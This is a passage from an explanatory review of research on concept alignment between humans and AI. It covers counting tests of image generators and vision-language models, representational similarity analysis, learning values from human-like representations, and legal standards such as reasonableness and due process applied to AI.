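Increasing the model from 350 million to 3 billion parameters helped a lot, but the next, nearly sevenfold increase hardly helped. All three versions did worse with odd adjectives, although the difference for the largest was significant on only one of two measures. Someone who understands "three" can apply it to spiky dogs as easily as to fluffy ones. Young children often can't do this. Mix (2002) described a 26-month-old who gave one treat to each of his dogs but did not give one pea to each of his toy trains.

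The largest model was fairly reliable up to four and somewhat better than the others at five and six, but had great difficulty from seven onward. Rane and colleagues conclude that none of the three versions showed the inductive step by which children move from the first few numbers to all the rest. They compare the models to children aged about three to four.

The one exception among the larger numbers was "nine", where all three versions did better than the trend would suggest. The two larger versions often arranged the nine objects in a three-by-three grid. Rane and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that such pictures were common in the training data. If so, the model had learned what a picture of nine things tends to look like, which would not help it draw eight or ten. This is the study's most useful observation for Rane's wider argument, because it shows how a correct answer can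 come from something other than the human concept. *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024) reports that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, sometimes responded to a request for a certain number of dots by drawing the wrong number of dots in the shape of the digit.

The study tested only three sizes of one model family, so it cannot show that counting generally improves at 3 billion parameters. Correlation can also be high when the counts are wrong. A generator that always drew twice as many lemons as requested would score a perfect 1. The comparison with an age group is doubtful too, because a model that resembles a four-year-old at one point may develop quite differently from a child. Testolin and colleagues applied the standard criteria for knower levels and classed DALL-E 3 as a four-knower, but two models that read images, GPT-4V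 and Gemini, came out as six-knowers. No child goes through that stage, because children who get past four go on to master counting in general.

### Counting in 2025 and 2026

Image generators have improved in many ways since Parti, but they still show the same pattern. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested 15 generators on the same range of counts as Rane, 1 to 15. They allowed four attempts per prompt and counted one correct picture as a success, but the best system, Google's Imagen 3, succeeded on only 43% of prompts. The systems scored roughly 60 to 80% for counts up to five, but nearly all scored below 10% for counts from 11 to 15. Breaking a large request into smaller ones generally didn't help.

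*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 100 and included pictures from five commercial systems, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Its score gives partial credit, so drawing 40 objects instead of 50 gets about 0.8. No commercial system reached 0.75 for counts up to 25, and none exceeded 0.16 for counts from 76 to 100. The OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3, so they are a poor guide to that company's later generators.

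Wadhwa and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits Parti's grids. Suppose a picture has room for M separate objects and the generator places n of them at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of objects, and each pair collides with probability 1/M, so the expected loss is roughly

n(n − 1) / 2M

when n is small compared with M. With room for 100 objects, a request for 10 loses about 0.4 of an object on average, and a request for 20 loses nearly 2. Doubling the request thus roughly quadruples the loss. A grid avoids collisions by giving every object its own place, and prompts that asked for a grid did score better than those that asked for a natural scene or a random arrangement, 0.45 against about 0.31. But collisions can't be the whole story, since they never produce too many objects.

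A low score doesn't show whether a generator follows large numbers loosely or ignores them. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *Same Layout, Different Count*. The generators they studied gradually turn random noise into a picture, so Yue and Vance kept the noise fixed and changed only the number in the prompt. For requests between two and eight, all five open models usually drew more objects when asked for more. Between 12 and 25, Qwen-Image still did so in 78% of the pairs whose counts differed, and FLUX.2 [klein] in 73%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so in 57% and FLUX.1-dev in 47%, about what chance would give. This partly vindicates Rane's use of correlation, which can detect loose following that a count of exact successes would mostly record as failure, though a good test of number needs both measures.

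Models that read images have improved much faster, though unevenly. In *CountQA* (2025), Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues tested 15 of them on photographs chosen for crowding and clutter. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact number 42.9% of the time, and it was wrong on nearly 40% of the questions with five objects or fewer. In *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026), Jia, Geng and colleagues measured how many black dots a model can count before its accuracy falls below 80%. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the two Gemini models were right only about half the time, and none of the other seven exceeded 25% when asked for a number directly.

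A limit of 150 is far beyond anything in Rane's study, and it doesn't prove that the models lack the principle of counting, since people who understand the principle also lose their place when counting a large crowd. But counting the objects in a picture corresponds to asking a child "how many?", which Rane and colleagues consider an easier test than Give-N. The evidence that models can pass the harder test, drawing a requested number of objects, remains much weaker.

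Jia and colleagues also tested whether models follow the principle that the order of counting doesn't matter. Anyone who understands this principle expects the same total from left to right as from right to left. They had models mark objects with numbered tags in one order and then in reverse. Reversing the order changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answers 51.5 percentage points more often than repeating the test did. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This comes closer than a correlation to testing the concept itself, because the principle follows from the human idea of number and a learned picture of "nine" would not supply it.

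### A missing concept or a failure to apply it?

An adult who sees twelve dots for a fraction of a second will probably get the number wrong, even though they understand "twelve". Machines may fail for a similar reason. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) trace many of the models' errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping each object's features together when the same internal resources represent several objects at once. People handle this by attending to one object at a time, and without time to do so, they can reliably judge the number of objects only up to about four to six.

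The models had similar limits. Their accuracy was high for one to five objects and fell sharply from six. In a search task, they always found a green circle among any number of red ones. But when the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that neither colour nor shape alone identified it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell as the researchers added more. The image-reading models also counted objects that differed in colour and shape better than identical ones. Campbell and colleagues had predicted this, because objects with different features interfere less with one another. The result is hard to explain if the models simply lack a concept of number. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), a later study of the inner workings of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reports that interference between overlapping representations does cause binding errors there.

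This complicates the counting study, because a generator that cannot keep seven apples apart will fail Give-N whether or not it represents "seven" correctly. Yue and Vance found that the encoded prompt in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium carried large numbers in the right order, even though those numbers had no consistent effect on how many objects the model drew. But if interference is the only problem, working through the objects one by one should help, and in Jia's experiments it mostly didn't. Numbered tags improved accuracy on photographs of 2 to 10 objects for four of nine models, and the improvement was clear for only one. Many models could not place the tags accurately enough to benefit. The results therefore give firmer support to Rane's description of the behaviour, in which success with small numbers doesn't extend to larger ones, than to any claim about which concept is missing.

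### Sameness and lessons from animals

Rane also helped to test whether models understand sameness. Rane, Campbell and Griffiths (2024), in *Investigating Same-Different Concept Understanding in Generative Multimodal Models*, found that image generators' grasp of "same" and "different" varied with whether the prompt concerned texture, colour, rotation or size. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, studied small vision networks that mostly performed at chance after ordinary training. With meta-learning, which rewards a network for adapting quickly to new tasks, the networks learned the relation from the same data and reached about 95% on most kinds of shape they had never seen. The earlier failure therefore came from the training method, not from a limit on what such networks can represent. In *Principles of Animal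 Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (2025), Rane and six co-authors warn that success can also mislead, citing chimpanzees that picked matching pictures more than 90% of the time but had memorised 17 separate rules instead of learning to match. They urge researchers to look for such alternative explanations, vary the materials and study the pattern of errors. In the submitted version, they tried this on GPT-4o with transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". GPT-4o scored 100% on simple questions and 78% when the prompt ranked animals in the reverse of their real sizes. When it had to learn the order of seven unrelated words from being told "correct" or "incorrect", it scored 40% on new pairs, roughly chance. This last task also requires a model to realise that the words form a ranking, so the low score may reflect a failure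 to look for an order rather than an inability to reason with one.

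## How can human and machine understanding be compared, and what standard should machines meet?

As the counting tests showed, a machine's right and wrong answers don't always reveal what it understands. Researchers therefore also compare representations, the internal forms in which minds and models encode information. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Rane is one of its 33 authors, so it is a better guide to the field than to Rane's own views.

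Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' representations agree. According to the survey, researchers studying it usually make five choices: which data to present, which two systems to compare, how to measure each system, how to turn the measurements into a comparable form, and how to score the agreement. In a 2008 study, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people. They recorded the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with a scanner. They made a table for each species showing how differently the brain responded to the two pictures in each pair, then correlated the tables.

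That study aimed to measure alignment. A second aim is to bring representations into a shared space, for example by mapping different people's brain activity onto common dimensions so that researchers can pool the data. A third is to increase alignment by changing one of the systems, usually the machine.

### A worked example

Kriegeskorte's method, representational similarity analysis, compares the relations between items, so it doesn't require matching individual neurons in one system to those in another. In the following invented example, a person and an image model rate from 0 to 1 how similar photographs of a wolf in snow, a fox in snow and a camel on sand are to one another.

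| Pair | Person | Model | Model, with the fox on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and fox | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wolf and camel | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fox and camel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every column averages 0.4. The person's ratings differ from that average by 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, and the model's by 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3. To get the correlation, multiply these differences pair by pair, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

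r = (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.09) / √(0.26 × 0.38) ≈ 0.99

The model could be comparing only the backgrounds, even though it seems to represent animals almost exactly as the person does. Suppose a photograph of a fox on sand replaces the one in snow. The person's ratings stay the same because the person is judging the animals. The model's ratings change to those in the last column, and the correlation falls to −0.80.

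Muttenthaler and colleagues warn about this problem, which arises whenever two features occur together in the test material. They cite neurons in the language model BERT that seemed to encode song titles in one dataset and dates of historical events in another. The result of a comparison also depends on the choice of score. Suppose one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, while another does the reverse. A regression that predicts one system's activity from the other's would score them as identical because both contain the same information, but similarity analysis would score them as very different.

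Even a sound score doesn't show how a system uses what it represents, so Rane and colleagues treat matching representations only as clues to shared concepts. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) adds that researchers may measure concepts that have little bearing on how well a model performs its task. The survey also notes that two systems can represent things differently and still produce the same outputs, so representational alignment neither guarantees aligned behaviour nor is required for it. This is compatible with Rane's thesis only if two systems can share a concept without having similar internal structures, for example by drawing the same distinctions and applying them in the same way to new cases.

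### Do human-like representations help a machine learn values?

The most direct evidence comes from Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as asking a police officer for directions or stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and recruited 400 people. Half judged how similar pairs of actions were, and half rated the actions from 0 to 100 for one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty.

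The researchers then obtained similarity tables for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each table to a simple learning program. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten available actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of it. It estimated the value of untried actions from the rewards for similar ones, so a table that put theft close to asking for directions would make its estimates less accurate. The program learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

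The table below shows how the results for five of the ten qualities correlated with each model's agreement with people about similarity. Bad actions are those people rated below 50.

| Quality | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
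| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like tables helped the program judge new actions for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on the individual. The evidence that such tables make learning safer is weaker. For morality, loyalty, compassion and integrity, programs with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions while learning, though Wynn and colleagues report that these were mostly just below the cutoff and that severely bad actions were much rarer.

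Models that agree more with people may also be better in other ways, so these correlations alone don't show that the agreement helped. Wynn and colleagues therefore shifted the models' tables gradually toward the human one, and the results improved for every model. This is good evidence that the human table contains useful information, but some of that information may already be about values. People may call stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver similar partly because both are wrong. The same table helped with qualities as different as loyalty and enjoyability, so it contains more than a single moral score. Still, the experiment can't separate shared concepts from shared values.

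Chat models that chose the actions themselves had little left to learn. Most of the nine tested averaged less than one immoral action, and the correlation between human-like representations and reward fell to 0.1. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how a machine learns an unfamiliar person's values from limited feedback than to whether today's chat models know that theft is wrong.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that models whose representations were very close to people's or very far from them learned new tasks from a few examples better than models in between, so more alignment doesn't always improve learning. But researchers can now make representations more human-like without sacrificing performance. For *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), published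 in *Nature* in November 2025, Muttenthaler's team trained a teacher model to imitate people's judgments of which images are alike, then used it to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgments better, from fine distinctions to broad categories, and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Because the project was about vision, whether such models would learn values more easily remains an open question.

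### The reasonable person

A similarity score doesn't determine how much agreement is enough. In "Concept Alignment", Rane and colleagues say AI systems should reach the standard we would reasonably expect of a human agent. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, looks to American law for an account of what is reasonable. Courts often judge conduct by asking what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. The reasonable person is more careful than the average person, and people can't escape the standard by pleading a lack of intelligence.

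In contract law, courts use the reasonable person standard to decide what someone's words commit them to. In a 1907 case, an employee named Embry threatened to quit unless his company renewed his contract, and its president told him, "go ahead, you're all right". The company later fired him, and the president said he had never meant to renew. The court ruled that a reasonable person would have understood a promise, whatever the president privately intended. Rane sees this as an advantage for AI because nobody knows how to define a model's intentions, but people can study how a reasonable listener would understand its words. In a more recent case, a Canadian airline's chatbot gave a customer false information, and a tribunal held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal was judging the company rather than the machine. Rane's paper moves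 between judging machines and judging companies by this standard, though a company can take every reasonable precaution and still have a system that behaves unreasonably.

In tort law, people are generally liable for negligence only if the harm was foreseeable. Rane's most useful case is *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which a young man cleaned a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court held the company liable because a gasoline explosion was foreseeable. Rane argues that AI developers likewise can't excuse a harm by saying nobody predicted the exact failure, because everyone knows these systems behave erratically.

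This argument depends on how broadly one describes the risk. "A gasoline explosion" is specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as using another cleaning fluid, but "erratic behaviour" covers almost anything an AI system might do wrong. If that description were enough, developers would be liable for nearly every accident, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Rane asks researchers to document which kinds of failure a given type of system is prone to, which could make her argument more precise.

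People who share most of their concepts can still disagree about a word, as the justices did in a criminal case, *Muscarello v. United States* (1998). The Supreme Court had to decide whether someone "carries" a gun by having it in their car. The majority said yes and cited dictionaries, the Bible and a newspaper search in which about a third of uses had the broader sense. Justice Ginsburg objected that the other two thirds had the narrower one. Rane points out that the justices could argue productively because they agreed on the meanings of so many other words. Rane wants models' word meanings to be transparent enough for people to argue with the models in the same way.

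Rane draws several technical goals from these cases. Researchers should study which interpretations of a model's words are reasonable, when its wording is too ambiguous, and whether it can foresee risks as a person would. They should also examine both the number and the kinds of mistakes it makes. Two lawyers were fined for filing a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented, an error they would hardly have expected from a human assistant. The kind of mistake matters because familiar mistakes are easier to guard against. But the goal of making fewer mistakes can conflict with the goal of making familiar ones. A self-driving car that killed fewer people than human drivers, but in stranger ways, would save lives while doing worse on Rane's measure.

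### Decisions that people can contest

A government must do more than behave reasonably when it takes away someone's benefits or liberty. In these cases, the US Constitution guarantees due process, which includes notice of the reasons, a chance to contest them and a neutral decision-maker. In a 2025 paper, Rane argues that current AI cannot guarantee these rights and that governments should not use it for decisions that require them.

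One of the two main cases Rane relies on is *KW v. Armstrong* (2016), in which adults with developmental disabilities challenged Idaho's cuts to their benefits. The state had calculated the cuts with a tool built from only 733 data points, after discarding more than half of its records. The state itself estimated that the tool would give 15% of people too little. Idaho claimed that the tool's details were a trade secret. The court rejected that claim and found that people could not effectively challenge the cuts because the state's notices didn't properly explain them.

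In *State v. Loomis* (2016), by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, even though its maker kept secret how it weighs different factors. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and reasoned that the defendant would have received the same sentence without the score. Rane replies that if the score makes no difference, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, it needs open scrutiny. These two options leave out the possibility that a score affects some defendants' sentences but not others', though that also calls for scrutiny.

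Both cases support Rane's complaint about secrecy. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe a wider version of the problem, in which even people with good claims often settle or lose because the decisive facts are hidden in proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. Rane compares such secrecy unfavourably with that of Coca-Cola, which keeps its formula secret but must list its ingredients.

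Rane's larger claim is that disclosure wouldn't be enough, because even the makers of a large neural network can't fully explain its decisions. Neither the Idaho case nor the COMPAS case tests this, since Idaho's software ran a spreadsheet and nobody outside COMPAS's maker could tell whether that tool was complicated. Human judges can't give a full causal account of their decisions either, and they are legally required only to give reasons that others can challenge. A language model can write reasons too, but Rane answers that its explanations are often false yet convincing, and that its words may not mean what readers think. Due process is therefore a practical argument for concept alignment. People also give false reasons, as Rane acknowledges, but they can be questioned and held to account.

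Some models are simple enough to understand directly. In a regression, anyone with access to the coefficients can see how much each factor counts, and a shallow decision tree resembles a flowchart that an official might follow. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, favours such models and told Duke Law (2026) that "a black box system offers no notice". Rane agrees that interpretable models are easier to contest but notes that models with more predictive power are often more complex. Even simple models need plain explanations, because the people affected usually have no technical training.

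### Difficulties with a human standard

Ideas of what is reasonable differ between places and change over time. Rane notes that people once thought it unreasonable for women to be lawyers, and values the law because it lets people challenge such ideas. To challenge an AI's idea of what is reasonable, ordinary people would need explanations they can understand and dispute. Rane also warns that drones looking for poachers in African national parks might mistake a farmer protecting livestock for a poacher if their software was built in an American laboratory, and so recommends involving local communities early. That could correct the drone's concept of a poacher, but it wouldn't settle whose view should prevail when communities disagree.

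A human standard may also be too low for machines that can do what no person can. If a car's sensors detect a pedestrian in complete darkness and the car hits them, the collision shouldn't be excused just because a human driver would have seen nothing. Rane treats human standards as a minimum, and exempts systems such as AlphaGo as long as they stay within a confined task. But a minimum doesn't determine how much more to require. A test that Rane describes from product liability law is more helpful. Under this test, a product can be defective if its makers failed to use a reasonable alternative design, so a court could compare the car with a better-designed car instead of with a human driver.

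Courts usually decide what was reasonable after someone has been hurt, while developers need to know beforehand. A speed limit is a rule drivers can check in advance, but "don't drive too fast for the weather" is a standard whose meaning depends on the circumstances. Rane accepts that nobody can list every reasonable action in advance and suggests using psychology and social science to learn what people consider reasonable in different settings. The 2025 paper adds that companies can use due process as a checklist before deploying a system.

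Training a model toward reasonableness still requires some way to score it, and Rane is wary of crude scores. In a 1983 case, a Nevada judge told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten, and the state's supreme court rejected the use of a number. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to label an answer "reasonable", "neutral" or "unreasonable" from the question and answer alone. This is convenient for training, but it narrows the standard by leaving out most of the circumstances a court would consider, and it depends on the model already having a sound idea of what is reasonable.

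### Legal alignment

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose using much more of the law than Rane does. They would design AI systems to follow legal rules as if they were human, to interpret their instructions with methods that judges use, and to borrow legal structures such as the duties an agent owes to the person it represents. Like Rane, they regard the law as a minimum, but they clearly separate system design from the question of who pays when a system causes harm, which they leave mainly to regulation and liability law. This separation avoids the ambiguity in Rane's paper over whether the machine or its maker has to be reasonable.

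Their main argument is that democratic laws are more legitimate than principles written by companies, because the laws come from public processes that people can influence and contest. Companies currently write most of the principles that guide their models. The argument answers the question of whose standard should apply better than Rane does, at least within one country. Across borders, someone still has to choose among the laws of the places where the system operates, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Even broad legal coverage doesn't remove the need for shared concepts, because a system can't follow a law about carrying a gun without some understanding of what counts as carrying.

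Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that legal ideas such as intent may not suit AI systems. They say a legally aligned system would not commit fraud when marketing a product, but fraud usually depends on what the speaker knew or intended. Rane's approach to contracts offers a partial solution, since a court can ask what a reasonable customer would have understood without deciding what the machine meant. This approach wouldn't work for crimes such as murder, where the law classifies killings by the killer's state of mind.
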